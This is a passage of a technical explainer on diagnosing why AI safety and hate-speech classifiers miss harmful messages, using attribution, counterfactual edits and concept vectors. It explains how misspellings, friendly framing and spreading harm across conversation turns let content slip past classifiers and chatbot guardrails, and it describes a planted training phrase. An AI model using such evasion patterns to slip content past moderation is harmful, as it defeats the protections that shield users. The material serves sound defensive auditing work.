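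The coders looked at plots of the Shapley values while choosing the codes, so these percentages are not independent evidence that the values are correct. For example, if the plot showed that "not" had pushed a text towards "safe", they coded the miss as a failure to handle negation. Their agreement on a double-coded sample was moderate (kappa = 0.59). They did not code any hateful texts that the services caught, so the percentages, like Kumar and colleagues' list of reasons, do not show which features make a miss more likely.

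### Weak attributions and disagreement between methods

Dhara and Sheth applied Shapley values and integrated gradients to a RoBERTa classifier they had trained on Civil Comments. They describe the attributions for missed comments as typically "weak and diffuse", which they interpret as a failure to capture subtle or implicit toxicity. For correctly flagged comments, the Shapley values were concentrated on a few insulting or emotional words.

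The weak attributions fit the pattern of message A, but the study is small and qualitative. It describes misses in a single row of a table comparing types of comment. The paper does not state how many of the 120 misses the researchers examined, show any of them, or test whether the highlighted words affected the score.

Dhara and Sheth's selection of cases may also have produced part of the result, because they concentrated on confident predictions and avoided borderline ones. A confident miss has a very low score, so if the baseline's score is low too, completeness requires the attributions to add up to a small number. Individual attributions could still be large and cancel out, as the insult and the friendly words partly do in message B. The informative part of the finding is therefore that the attributions were spread thinly over the comment, not that their total was small.

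The paper shows attributions for a harmless comment that the classifier passed with 99.7% confidence. The words with the highest integrated gradients were "away", "war" and "to". A moderator could probably learn little from such a list, and Dhara and Sheth acknowledge that diffuse attributions are harder for people to interpret.

The two methods also gave different pictures of the same classifier. Shapley values picked out a few explicit words, while integrated gradients spread the credit over many more. This does not mean that either calculation was wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a function that returns the smaller of two inputs:

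$$F(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, x_2)$$

Suppose the inputs rise from a baseline of (0, 0) to (1, 3), so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients attribute the whole increase to $x_1$, because it is the smaller input at every point on the line. Shapley values attribute half to each input, because the output rises only once both have changed, and each is the last to change in half of the orders. Both sets of attributions add up to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between them somewhat subjective.

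If the methods give different results for a miss, the developer should edit the message to test which words affect the verdict. For example, if one method attributes the miss in message B to "thanks" and the other attributes it to "lovely", the developer can delete each word separately, then both together, and see which deletions change the verdict.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A single attribution score combines two properties, necessity and sufficiency, and a word can have one without the other. A word is necessary for a verdict if replacing it would change the verdict, and sufficient if the verdict would stay the same whatever the other words were. In "I hate women", the word "women" should be necessary for a verdict of hate speech, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech. It should not be sufficient, because many sentences about women are harmless. Balkır and colleagues measure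 the two properties separately.

Let $f$ be the classifier's verdict, $y$ the verdict "hateful" and $y'$ the verdict "not hateful". Word $i$ of the text is $a$, and $a'$ is a replacement. For texts $c$ similar to the original,

$$\text{necessity} = P\bigl(f(c_{i \leftarrow a'}) = y' \mid c_i = a,\ f(c) = y\bigr)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = P\bigl(f(c_{i \leftarrow a}) = y \mid c_i = a',\ f(c) = y'\bigr)$$

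A word's necessity is the probability that replacing it changes the verdict from hateful to harmless, and its sufficiency is the probability that inserting it changes the verdict from harmless to hateful.

The researchers estimate necessity and sufficiency by rewriting parts of the text. To measure a word's necessity, they blank out random sets of words that include it, and to measure its sufficiency, they blank out sets that leave it in place. A language model based on GPT-2 then fills each gap with one to seven tokens, and the classifier classifies the result. The necessity score gives more weight to rewrites that change few words, while the sufficiency score gives more weight to those that keep few of the original words. On average, about 100 rewrites contribute to each word's scores.

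Balkır and colleagues trained the infilling model only on texts labelled neutral, because a model trained on all the data might complete a sentence about Muslims with something hateful, as the two often occur together in the data. The classifier would then be right to flag the new sentence, but the word "Muslims" would wrongly seem sufficient to trigger the flag. Infilling also avoids deletions and mask placeholders, which can produce texts unlike anything the classifier normally encounters.

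They tested the method on six BERT classifiers, two for each of three datasets known by their first authors' names. In each pair, one classifier learned to detect hate speech and the other to detect abuse in general. The test sentences came from HateCheck, a set of short sentences designed to expose weaknesses in hate-speech classifiers. The table shows the average scores of the word "Muslims" in openly hateful sentences, and how often each classifier flagged neutral or positive sentences about Muslims.

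| Classifier | Necessity | Sufficiency | Shapley value | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.39 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 96% |

The abuse classifiers trained on the Founta and Davidson data have almost the same Shapley value for "Muslims", but the Founta one flagged harmless sentences more than three times as often. Their sufficiency scores reflect this difference, at 0.82 for Founta and 0.41 for Davidson. Necessity scores reflect a different error, which is flagging insults aimed at objects. The Founta abuse classifier, which has the lowest necessity score, flagged 37% of these sentences, such as a complaint about cauliflower, while the Vidgen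 hate classifier, which has the highest, flagged none.

All these scores explain why a classifier judged a message hateful. They may also help to predict misses, though the researchers did not test this. If replacing "Muslims" almost always changes the verdict from hateful to harmless, the classifier probably also passes hateful messages that refer to Muslims without naming them. Consistent with this, Hartmann and colleagues found that the services they audited relied heavily on group names to detect hate, and that about one in nine of the misses they coded referred to the group in an unusual way.

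The inference is uncertain because the infilling model usually changes what the sentence means. It might turn "I hate women" into "I hate surprises", which any classifier should pass. A high necessity score for the group's name therefore partly reflects correct behaviour. A developer could test whether the classifier depends on the name itself by replacing the name with a description that readers would recognise as the same group and checking whether the verdict changes.

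A classifier's dependence on group names would also affect how to interpret weak attributions. Suppose its score is the smaller of two quantities, one measuring contempt and the other measuring mention of a group. A message with plenty of contempt but no recognised group name scores zero, the same as the baseline. Shapley values and integrated gradients then give the contemptuous words an attribution of zero, even though the classifier detects them and would flag the message if it included a recognised group name. Attributions near zero therefore do not prove that the classifier failed to detect anything harmful in the text.

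The infilling method could also be used to explain a miss. For a masked cue, it would probably be more useful to keep the neutral infills and look for words whose replacement raises the score than to measure how necessary each word is for the verdict "safe". Replacing "lovely" with "birthday" in message B adds no new offence, so if the classifier then flags the message, the insult must already have been there. Measuring necessity for "safe" would require the model to fill the gaps with hateful text, and nearly every word would then seem necessary, because a hateful phrase would get the message flagged wherever it appeared.

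### Attribution over a whole conversation

When harm is spread over several turns, attribution has to cover the whole conversation. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (Subramanian, Islam and Khan, 2026) presents MTAG-Probe, a model trained to find the parts of a user's messages that led a chatbot to give an unsafe answer, which the paper calls a guardrail failure. Such a failure is the chatbot's rather than a classifier's, but finding the same passages would also help explain why a classifier missed them.

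To create training labels for MTAG-Probe, the researchers replaced a turn, or a phrase within it, with neutral text, such as a request to summarise the discussion so far. The chatbot then answered the altered conversation, and a second language model scored how unsafe the answers were. The researchers labelled the replaced text as strong evidence if the score fell by at least 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, and as weak evidence if it fell by 0.25 to 0.40. MTAG-Probe learned to predict these labels, so it can highlight evidence in a new conversation without repeating the experiments. It gives each user turn and each token its own score, taking the rest of the conversation into account.

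To test the highlights, the researchers deleted the 15% of the user's words that MTAG-Probe ranked highest in 182 unsafe test conversations. This changed MTAG-Probe's verdict from unsafe to safe in 48.4% of cases. Deleting the same number of random words did so in 11.2% of cases, and deleting words that merely sound dangerous did so in 1.1%. Most of the effect came from choosing the right turns, since deleting random passages of the same lengths within those turns still changed 44.0% of the verdicts.

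A harder test is whether the deletions change the chatbot's behaviour. The researchers deleted the words and had the chatbot answer the rest of the conversation again. They counted only cases in which the chatbot's final answer was still unsafe when they reran the conversation without deletions. One set of judges found 99 such cases, and a different judge found 51:

| Words deleted (15%) | Final answer became safe, first judges (99 cases) | Final answer became safe, other judge (51 cases) |
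|---|---|---|
| MTAG-Probe's highest-ranked | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| Random | 49.5% | 43.1% |
| Dangerous-sounding | 33.5% | 39.9% |

The highlighted words clearly matter more than random ones. But random deletions also made nearly half the answers safe, so a safe answer after a deletion is only modest evidence that the deleted words caused the original unsafe answer.

MTAG-Probe also ranked the evidence better than integrated gradients did. Its average precision, a measure of how well a ranking puts the true evidence first, was 91.5% for turns, compared with 76.0% for integrated gradients. For passages within turns, MTAG-Probe scored 98.8% and integrated gradients 82.5%, while a random ranking would score about 82.4%. The comparison favours MTAG-Probe because the test labels come from the same kind of replacement experiment that it was trained to predict, whereas integrated gradients measured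 how each word affected the probability of the unsafe answer.

As a check independent of those experiments, two annotators marked the essential turns before seeing any highlights. In 116 of the 117 conversations that both judged at least partly unsafe, MTAG-Probe's highlights overlapped with the turns each had marked. However, the annotators agreed that the outcome was unsafe in only 64% of the 182 conversations, so many of the original labels are doubtful. MTAG-Probe also highlighted supposed evidence in 42.2% of 587 harmless conversations designed to resemble harmful ones. A developer should therefore confirm that a conversation is harmful before relying on the highlights.

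Subramanian and colleagues tested whether the highlights mattered to other classifiers, using 8,057 harmful conversations from an outside dataset called Geometry. Llama Guard 3 flagged only 926 of them. Deleting the highlighted 15% of the user's words changed its verdict to "safe" in 50.6% of those cases, compared with 17.7% for random deletions. The test gives no information about the 7,131 conversations that Llama Guard passed, because their verdicts were already "safe" before any words were deleted.

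A different experiment could use the highlights to explain those misses. MTAG-Probe flagged 45.2% of the same conversations, or about 3,640. Llama Guard flagged 926, so it missed at least 2,700 of the conversations that MTAG-Probe flagged. A developer could submit the highlighted turns from each of these to Llama Guard without the rest of the conversation. If Llama Guard flags them, the surrounding text was masking the harm. If it doesn't, the developer could restate the user's request in plain words and see whether Llama Guard flags that.

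## How can an explanation name something that is not in the text?

A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia. If the patient has no chills and coughs up no phlegm, the doctor will probably diagnose flu, partly because those symptoms are missing. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses this example to introduce the pertinent negative, a term from medicine for a factor whose absence is necessary for the conclusion. Word-by-word attribution cannot find pertinent negatives, because it scores only the words in the message. To name something that is missing, a developer has to edit the message, look at other messages, or examine the network's internal units.

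### Pertinent negatives

Dhurandhar and colleagues look for the smallest addition that changes a network's verdict. Let $x_0$ be the input, $t_0$ the class the network gives it, and $\delta$ the addition. They minimise

$$c\,f(x_0,\delta) + \beta\lVert\delta\rVert_1 + \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + \gamma\,\lVert x_0+\delta-\mathrm{AE}(x_0+\delta)\rVert_2^2$$

where

$$f(x_0,\delta) = \max\Bigl\{[\mathrm{Pred}(x_0+\delta)]_{t_0} - \max_{i\neq t_0}[\mathrm{Pred}(x_0+\delta)]_i,\ -\kappa\Bigr\}.$$

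$\mathrm{Pred}$ gives the network's score for each class. The term $f$ decreases as the highest score among the other classes rises relative to the original class's score, and stops decreasing once it exceeds that score by a margin $\kappa$. The next two terms keep the addition small and confine it to a few features. The last term uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it. Autoencoders reconstruct unusual inputs badly, so this term penalises unrealistic additions. The constants $c$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the relative weights.

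For a safety classifier with a single logit $F$ and threshold $\tau$, the lead of "safe" over "harmful" is $\tau - F(x)$, so the first term becomes

$$f(x_0,\delta) = \max\{\tau - F(x_0+\delta),\ -\kappa\}.$$

The search then adds material to a missed message until the logit is above the threshold by $\kappa$.

Dhurandhar and colleagues first tried the method on handwritten digits, which appear as bright strokes on a black background. A black pixel has the value zero, so "adding something" means brightening black pixels. The network labelled one image a 3 partly because the image lacked a short horizontal line at the top that would have made it a 5.

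They also explained a network's risk ratings for a company's invoices. One high-risk invoice had two pertinent negatives: the vendor was not registered with the company and had no business identification number. Experts reviewed explanations for 45 invoices and accepted 94.7% of the pertinent negatives. This shows that the explanations were plausible, but not that they matched the network's computation. Adding the pertinent negatives changed the rating every time, but this doesn't independently confirm the explanations, because the search selects additions that change it.

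It is less clear what "adding something" means for words. A word has no brightness to raise gradually from zero, and a new word can change the meaning of the words around it, as "not" does. A ten-word message also has 11 places for an extra word, so a vocabulary of 50,000 words gives 550,000 possible one-word additions. Even photographs cause difficulty. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) point out that black pixels in a natural image can carry meaning, so they do not simply stand for absence.

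Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations*, simplify the problem by looking for the smallest change of any kind that gives a different verdict $y'$:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert\delta\rVert_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad h(x_0+\delta) = y'$$

Here $h$ is the classifier. If $x' = x_0+\delta$, this is the search for the nearest input with the verdict $y'$, which is a counterfactual edit. Any method for finding counterfactual edits can therefore find pertinent negatives in this broader sense.

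Artelt and Hammer's $\delta$ can remove features as well as add them, which matters when explaining why a classifier missed a harmful message. In the earlier example "You are an idiot, but thank you for the lovely cake", deleting the thanks and the compliment is enough to make the classifier flag the message. A search limited to additions would have to insert a second insult, and a developer might wrongly conclude that the original message lacked an insult.

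The smallest edit can also be uninformative. Take a linear classifier, $F(x) = w\cdot x + b$. If the features can change freely, the cheapest way to raise the logit to the threshold is to change only the feature $k$ with the largest weight in absolute value:

$$\delta_k = \frac{\tau - F(x_0)}{w_k}, \qquad \delta_i = 0 \ \text{ for } i \neq k$$

The choice of $k$ does not depend on the message, so if the feature is a particular swear word, every miss is explained by the absence of that word. Adding the word creates a new offence, just as adding "idiot" does in the message about the nicer office. Neither version of the optimisation problem rules out such an edit, and neither does the autoencoder, since a message with an added insult may be realistic.

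### Editing text until the verdict changes

Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, use a language model to make the edits. To train this editor, they hide the words that most affect the classifier's score and have the editor restore them from the remaining text and the label. To explain a verdict, they hide parts of the text but give the editor the opposite label, so it fills the gaps with words that suit that label. They vary how much they hide, up to 55% of the text, and stop once an edit changes the verdict.

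In tests on film reviews, newsgroup posts and reading-comprehension questions, MiCE changed 91.5% to 100% of the verdicts. The average edit affected 17% to 33% of the words. The researchers also compared its edits with people's edits of 76 reviews. The edits were similar in size, but MiCE altered only about 30% of the words that people had altered. Several different small edits can evidently reverse the same verdict.

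One of the MiCE examples resembles a miss, because the classifier gave a wrong answer and the researchers wanted to know why it had not given the right one. In the story, a nervous passenger thanks his friend for "those two trips" in a small plane and explains that they were his first and his last. The classifier answered that he had flown twice. When MiCE removed the joke, the answer changed to "only once", which suggests that the classifier had taken the joke literally.

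Ross and colleagues also showed that an edit can reveal a cue that is absent from the input. They planted the phrase "It is interesting to note that" near the correct answer in 10% of a classifier's training examples, so that the classifier would learn to rely on it. Its test accuracy was 84%, the same as an ordinary classifier's, so accuracy did not expose the fault. But 17.2% of MiCE's edits contained the phrase. In the example they give, the phrase does not occur in the original text, so no attribution method could have highlighted it.

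This success may depend on the editor's training data. Ross and colleagues normally train the editor on the same data as the classifier, so that data probably contained the planted phrase many times. Someone who audits a commercial service does not have its training data, so their editor might never produce the phrase that matters.

MiCE is also slow, at about 15 seconds per film review, and its edits can include unnecessary changes. A developer can undo each change separately to see which ones the new verdict depends on.

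Polyjuice, developed by Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021), is a version of GPT-2 that rewrites sentences and gives the user more control over the edits. The user can choose the kind of edit and mark where it should go. *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023) lists eight kinds, including negation, insertion, deletion and changes of quantifier, such as "some" to "all". Polyjuice does not use the classifier to generate edits. As the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) explains, the edits become explanations only after someone runs the classifier on them and keeps those that change the prediction most.

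Chemmengath, Azad and colleagues (2021), in *Let the CAT out of the bag*, add a name for what changed. Their method, CAT, uses 42 attributes, each of which is a news topic with a score $\zeta_i$ from a separate classifier. An edit from $x$ to $x'$ adds attribute $i$ if

$$\zeta_i(x') - \zeta_i(x) > t$$

for a fixed $t$, and removes it if the score falls by more than $t$. The search favours short, fluent edits that clearly change at least one attribute but not many. For example, a classifier labelled the headline "Movie Studios to sue illegal film file traders" as science and technology. Replacing "file" with "tax" changed the label to business, and CAT reported that the edit had added entertainment and politics and removed cryptography.

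For a safety classifier, the attributes might be "addresses the reader", "mentions a group" and "expresses contempt". If the classifier changes its verdict on many missed inputs when "expresses contempt" rises and the other two stay the same, the developer has found a cause that those misses share, even though each input needed a different edit.

However, the names depend on the attribute classifiers, which can also make mistakes. When an edit changed a sink from chrome to "rust colored", CAT reported that the edit had added the topic of space. Chemmengath and colleagues explain this by the importance of rust in space exploration, but an error by the attribute classifier seems more likely. An attribute classifier for contempt might also miss the veiled remarks that the safety classifier misses.

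Neither MiCE nor CAT was tested on abusive text, which an editor can have trouble rewriting. *LIME-LLM* (2026) presents a method that replaces words with fluent neutral alternatives instead of deleting them, and tests it on the hate-speech dataset HateXplain. A rival method, which asks a language model to paraphrase whole texts, failed to produce valid explanations for 86% of the HateXplain texts. The paper suggests that paraphrasing toxic text may trigger the language model's safety filters. Editing a missed text to make its abuse more explicit could trigger them too, so a developer may have to write some of the edits by hand.

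A milder edit is to swap one group for another. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) uses a language model to replace the social group in a sentence while keeping the toxicity level the same. If a classifier misses a contemptuous remark about one group but flags the same remark about another, the group's name explains the difference.

### One change at a time

A developer who has found a miss can do without a general editor and test a few specific changes, each of which makes the message plainer in one respect. Suppose Sam spoke last at a meeting, and a colleague then posts "Thanks for the biscuits! Whoever spoke last today is a muppit." An invented classifier flags anything above 0 and passes this message. The developer makes each change to the original message separately:

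| Change | Edited part | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| None | | −2.6 |
| Remove the friendly framing | "Thanks for the biscuits!" deleted | −2.0 |
| Restore the ordinary spelling | "…is a muppet" | +0.4 |
| Supply the context | "Sam spoke last today" added | −2.4 |
| Name the target | "Sam is a muppit" | −2.3 |
| State the insult openly | "…is stupid" | +0.9 |

Restoring the spelling changes the classifier's verdict, so the message contained a disguised cue. Removing the thanks raises the logit by only 0.6, so the thanks do not explain the miss.

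Stating the insult openly also changes the verdict, but this suggests a missing cue only if smaller additions to the message fail to change it. It is therefore best to try the smallest additions first. If naming the target had been enough to change the verdict, the classifier would seem to respond to insults only when it can identify the target.

Sometimes no single change is enough. If the message had begun "Thanks for the lovely biscuits, you're a star!", its logit might have been −3.8. Correcting the spelling would raise it to −0.8 and deleting the friendly opening would raise it to −2.0, but doing both would raise it to +1.0. In this case, the misspelling disguises the insult and the friendly opening masks it. Five possible changes have only 31 combinations, so a developer can easily test them all.

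Some changes in score have little to do with the meaning of the edit. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) describes a prompt about a girl and her piglet that led the language model OLMo to produce toxic text in 26 of 100 runs. Masking "piglet" reduced this to 1 run, but masking "and" reduced it to 4. Developers should therefore also try some irrelevant edits to the missed message, and make the same plain-language edits to a harmless message. If correcting "muppit" also gets a remark about a puppet show flagged, the classifier is reacting to the word alone.

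Results from many pairs of messages can show whether disguise is usually the problem. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) studies language models as hate-speech classifiers and reports that one of them, Hy4, systematically missed both misogynistic statements and their obfuscated versions, so undoing the disguise would not have helped. The paper concludes that the model consistently applies a different definition of hate speech, which would be a gap in its policy or training.

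The share of pairs in which both verdicts are correct is a poor way to detect this. If the error rates on the two versions are $e_1$ and $e_2$, and $\varphi$ is the correlation between the errors, then

$$P(\text{both correct}) = (1-e_1)(1-e_2) + \varphi\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}.$$

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* finds that on published counterfactual pairs, the share of pairs with both versions classified correctly was always within 0.008 of $(1-e_1)(1-e_2)$, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the error rates on the two versions. That is the share independent errors would give. But if a model errs on 2% of each version, even a correlation of 0.4 between the errors adds only 0.008, so such a small difference doesn't rule out correlated errors. The developer should therefore check which inputs the classifier misses in both their plain and disguised versions.

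### Units that respond to absence

All the edits above treat the classifier as a closed box. Hesse and colleagues looked inside image classifiers for what they call encoded absences. A unit encodes the absence of a concept if the concept's presence lowers the unit's activation:

$$f_j([x, C=1]) < f_j([x, C=0])$$

Here $f_j$ is the activation of unit $j$, and $C$ records whether the concept is present in an otherwise unchanged input $x$. An image classifier can use such a unit to tell similar dogs apart. An Irish setter has a setter's snout and feet and lacks a spaniel's features.

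The mechanism has two parts. The unit needs a positive signal to make it active, which can come from another concept or from a constant, and it needs a negative connection from a unit that detects the concept. For instance, a unit might compute

$$z = \max(0,\ 2 - 3c)$$

where $c$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. The unit's activation is 2 without the concept and 0 with it.

Ordinary attribution finds only the source of the positive signal. Hesse and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether an image of coloured pixels contained a green one. When it did not, integrated gradients for the output "no green" highlighted the red and blue pixels. These pixels kept the output active, but the decision depended on the absence of a green pixel, which the method could not highlight.

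Their solution, non-target attribution, is to compute the attribution for one class on images that belong to other classes. In an image with a green pixel, that pixel gets a large negative attribution for "no green", which reveals that the output relies on its absence. They also adapt feature visualisation, which normally looks for the input that activates a unit most. Such an input contains as little as possible of whatever suppresses the unit, so they look for the input that activates it least:

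$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x z_j(x)$$

To test whether such inputs suppress the units, they took the 100 images that most activated each unit in the last layer of VGG19, a standard image classifier, and pasted a small patch into one corner of each image. The average activation was 2.98 without a patch and 2.68 with a random one, so covering part of the image had only a small effect. The average fell to 0.94 with the patches that activated the unit least. The effect was statistically significant in all 512 units.

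A unit can meet this definition even if detecting an absence is not its main function. The definition requires only that some concept lower the unit's activation, which is probably true of most units with negative connections. Suppression alone also had a modest effect on verdicts. In another classifier, ResNet-50, pasting in eight least-activating patches changed 84% of correct verdicts, compared with 8% for random patches, but a patch that shows part of another animal can also add evidence for that animal. When the researchers prevented any unit's activation from rising, so that the patches could only suppress, the figures were 8.2% and 3.5%.

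### Skin lesions with coloured patches

In a public collection of skin-lesion photographs, coloured patches often appear beside benign lesions. Hesse and colleagues exaggerated this pattern in a training set of 1,168 images, in which every benign lesion had a patch and no malignant one did. A network could then classify a lesion as benign because a patch was present, or as malignant because there was none.

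The usual correction adds a penalty during training whenever the patch receives attribution for the correct class. Since only benign images had patches, this penalised the patch's influence on the "benign" output but not on the "malignant" output. Hesse and colleagues added a second penalty for the other output:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\left(\frac{|A(x,t)\,P|}{|P|} + \frac{|A(x,t')\,P|}{|P|}\right)$$

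$L_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary training loss, $P$ marks the area of the patch, and $A(x,t)$ and $A(x,t')$ are the attributions for the correct class and the other class. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly, averaged over five training runs.

| Training | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, patch | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
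| No correction | 99 | 0 | 4 | 100 |
| Penalty for the correct class | 88 | 17 | 66 | 96 |
| Penalties for both classes | 88 | 43 | 74 | 91 |

A false negative here is a malignant lesion that the network calls benign. With the usual penalty, the network still missed 83% of the malignant lesions that had a patch, apparently because it kept treating the lack of a patch as evidence of malignancy. The second penalty reduced this to 57%.

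Hesse and colleagues' method evidently left much of the bias in place, since the network missed 57% of malignant lesions with a patch and only 12% of those without. They conclude that the method removes the bias because average accuracy on an unbiased test set was 81%, the same as for a network trained on unbiased images. But that test set seems to contain no patches, because its accuracies for each class exactly match those for images without patches. The network could therefore do well on it and still rely on patches.

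### Classifiers with a single score

A safety classifier with a single logit has no separate output for "safe". Its score for "safe" is the logit with the sign reversed, $G(x) = -F(x)$. With the same baseline, integrated gradients and Shapley values both satisfy

$$\phi_i(G) = \phi_i(-F) = -\phi_i(F),$$

so the attribution for "safe" on a flagged text is the ordinary attribution with its sign reversed. If "idiot" contributes +3 to "harmful", it contributes −3 to "safe". The second penalty from the skin-lesion experiment would be redundant for such a classifier, since it would have the same value as the first.

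Non-target attribution is still useful for explaining misses, because it directs attention to other inputs. The missed message lacks the cue, but similar messages that the classifier flagged may contain it. Let $x_m$ be the miss and $x_f$ a flagged message with much the same meaning. If both attributions use baselines with the same score, that score cancels out:

$$F(x_f) - F(x_m) = \sum_i \phi_i(x_f) - \sum_i \phi_i(x_m)$$

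The earlier message "The office is nicer when you stay home" had a baseline of −2.0, contributions of +0.3 and a logit of −1.7. Suppose the classifier flags "The office is nicer without you because nobody can stand you" with a logit of +0.9. Its contributions total +2.9, including +2.8 from "nobody can stand you". The two logits differ by 2.6, mainly because of this phrase, which the missed message does not contain. This suggests that the classifier relies on openly stated contempt.

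The conclusion depends on how similar the missed and flagged messages are. A flagged message on another subject might contain an unrelated insult, and the comparison would show only that the missed message lacks that insult. A developer should use several close matches and check whether their highest attributions fall on the same kind of phrase. The developer can then test the explanation by adding that kind of phrase to the missed message without changing the message's meaning.

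A guard model that answers "safe" or "unsafe" has a separate logit for each word, so attributions for the two need not mirror each other. The hidden units of any classifier, even one with a single logit, may also encode absences. For example, a unit that contributes to "harmful" might be active only when a message contains no friendly words, which would produce masked cues. Hesse and colleagues experimented only on images and left language models to future work, so it is still an open question how often this happens in safety classifiers for text.

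## How can one find out which harmful ideas a classifier does not respond to?

Editing a missed message can show what would have got it flagged. Edits are less useful for learning whether a classifier responds to a whole idea, such as blaming an ethnic group for a disease, because people can express the idea in many ways. In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues devised a method for testing this in image classifiers. It can measure, for example, whether the idea of stripes raises a network's score for "zebra", even if nobody labelled stripes in the training images.

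### Concept activation vectors

Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022), in *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, adapted the method to text. The user defines a concept by collecting messages that express it. The classifier converts each message into a list of numbers, its representation, and computes the logit from that. Averaging the representations of a few of the collected messages gives a concept activation vector, a direction that stands for the concept:

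$$v_C^p = \frac{1}{N_v}\sum_{j=1}^{N_v} r_C^{j}$$

Here $r_C^j$ is the representation of the $j$-th message. The researchers collected 100 messages for each concept and averaged the representations of five chosen at random. They repeated this to get 1,000 vectors.

The next step is to see whether the logit rises when a message's representation moves slightly in that direction. If $f(x)$ is the representation of message $x$, and $h$ is the part of the network that computes the logit from it, the rate of change is the directional derivative

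$$S_{C,p}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0}\frac{h(f(x)+\epsilon v_C^p)-h(f(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h(f(x))\cdot v_C^p.$$

The TCAV score, named after Kim's method, is the share of messages in a set $X$ for which this derivative is positive:

$$\text{TCAV}_{C,p} = \frac{|\{x\in X : S_{C,p}(x)>0\}|}{|X|}$$

The researchers used 2,000 random tweets as $X$. A score near 1 means a small step towards the concept raises the logit of almost any tweet. The classifier's sensitivity to the concept is the average score over the 1,000 vectors.

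### Abuse that appeared with the pandemic

In 2020, people began to post abuse that blamed Asian people for COVID-19. Nejadgholi and colleagues tested whether classifiers trained on data collected before the pandemic would recognise it. They trained one RoBERTa classifier on Wikipedia comments and another on the Founta tweets, then ran both on two other collections of tweets, East-Asian Prejudice and COVID-HATE.

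The researchers counted an abusive tweet as explicit if its profanity, insults or rudeness would show someone who knew nothing about the pandemic that it was abusive. An implicit tweet might instead claim that China had released the virus as an attack. Explicit tweets made up 85% of the abusive tweets in COVID-HATE, but only 8% of those the researchers annotated in East-Asian Prejudice.

For comparison, they also trained classifiers on the pandemic tweets. The table leaves out tests that would have included a classifier's own training examples.

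| Training data | Recall, East-Asian Prejudice | Recall, COVID-HATE | Sensitivity, explicit abuse | Sensitivity, implicit abuse (East-Asian Prejudice) | Sensitivity, implicit abuse (COVID-HATE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 21% | 78% | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| Founta | 23% | 73% | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| East-Asian Prejudice | 73% | 58% | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| COVID-HATE | 66% | – | – | 0.35 | – |

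Both older classifiers missed more than three-quarters of the abuse in East-Asian Prejudice, and their sensitivity to the implicit abuse in that collection was zero.

Comparing recall alone somewhat exaggerates the contrast between the two collections. The Wikipedia classifier's precision on COVID-HATE was 61%, and 43% of those tweets were abusive, so it must have flagged about 38% of the harmless ones too. The same calculation gives about 8% for East-Asian Prejudice. The classifier flagged a larger share of both abusive and harmless tweets in COVID-HATE, probably because the harmless tweets there also contain a lot of swearing.

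The sensitivities could also reflect differences between the collections, since 86 of the 100 explicit examples came from COVID-HATE. However, the examples for the second implicit concept also came from COVID-HATE, and its scores of 0.32 and 0.19 are far below the explicit concept's 0.96 and 0.92, so explicitness does seem to matter.

Nejadgholi and colleagues report that 0.32 and 0.19 do not differ significantly from the scores for random tweets, but these averages conceal a wide spread. Scores between 0 and 1 that average 0.32 can have a standard deviation of at most

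$$\sqrt{0.32 \times 0.68} \approx 0.47,$$

and the reported figure is 0.44. Most of the 1,000 vectors must therefore have scored close to 0 or close to 1. For roughly a third of the samples of five tweets, the Wikipedia classifier did treat the concept as a sign of abuse. A developer should look at this spread as well as the average, because a different choice of examples could give a different answer.

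### What a zero score means

Nejadgholi and colleagues give three possible reasons for a score of zero. The concept may be absent from the training data, it may be unimportant to the classifier's decision, or the examples may have too little in common to define a concept. Neutral tweets about COVID-19 scored zero with every classifier. The older classifiers' training data did not cover the subject, while the East-Asian Prejudice training data included it in both abusive and harmless tweets. Random tweets scored zero because they have no common theme.

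A concept can score zero and still affect the logit. The score of 0.00 for random tweets means that a step towards them almost never raised the logit. The average of any group of tweets probably contains a component that all tweets share and that lowers the logit. Suppose the gradient is (2, −1), the average random tweet is (0, 1) and the average implicitly abusive tweet is (0.3, 1). The derivatives are −1 and −0.4, so both concepts score zero. But the part that distinguishes the abusive tweets, (0.3, 0), has a derivative of +0.6, so the classifier in this example does respond to implicit abuse, only too weakly to offset the −1 from the shared component.

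Subtracting the average of the random tweets would reveal the response. Lee and colleagues describe this kind of subtraction, between average representations with and without a concept, as a simple and powerful way to find safety-related directions in chatbots. Kim's original method also uses random examples, training a linear classifier to separate them from the concept's examples. Nejadgholi and colleagues found plain averages more stable than this method, whose results depended so heavily on the choice of random messages that they were not reproducible.

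A low sensitivity score also does not guarantee that the classifier will miss the abuse. The classifier trained on COVID-HATE had a sensitivity of 0.35 to the implicit abuse in East-Asian Prejudice, which again did not differ significantly from random, but it still caught 66% of the abusive tweets in that dataset.

### Choosing new training examples

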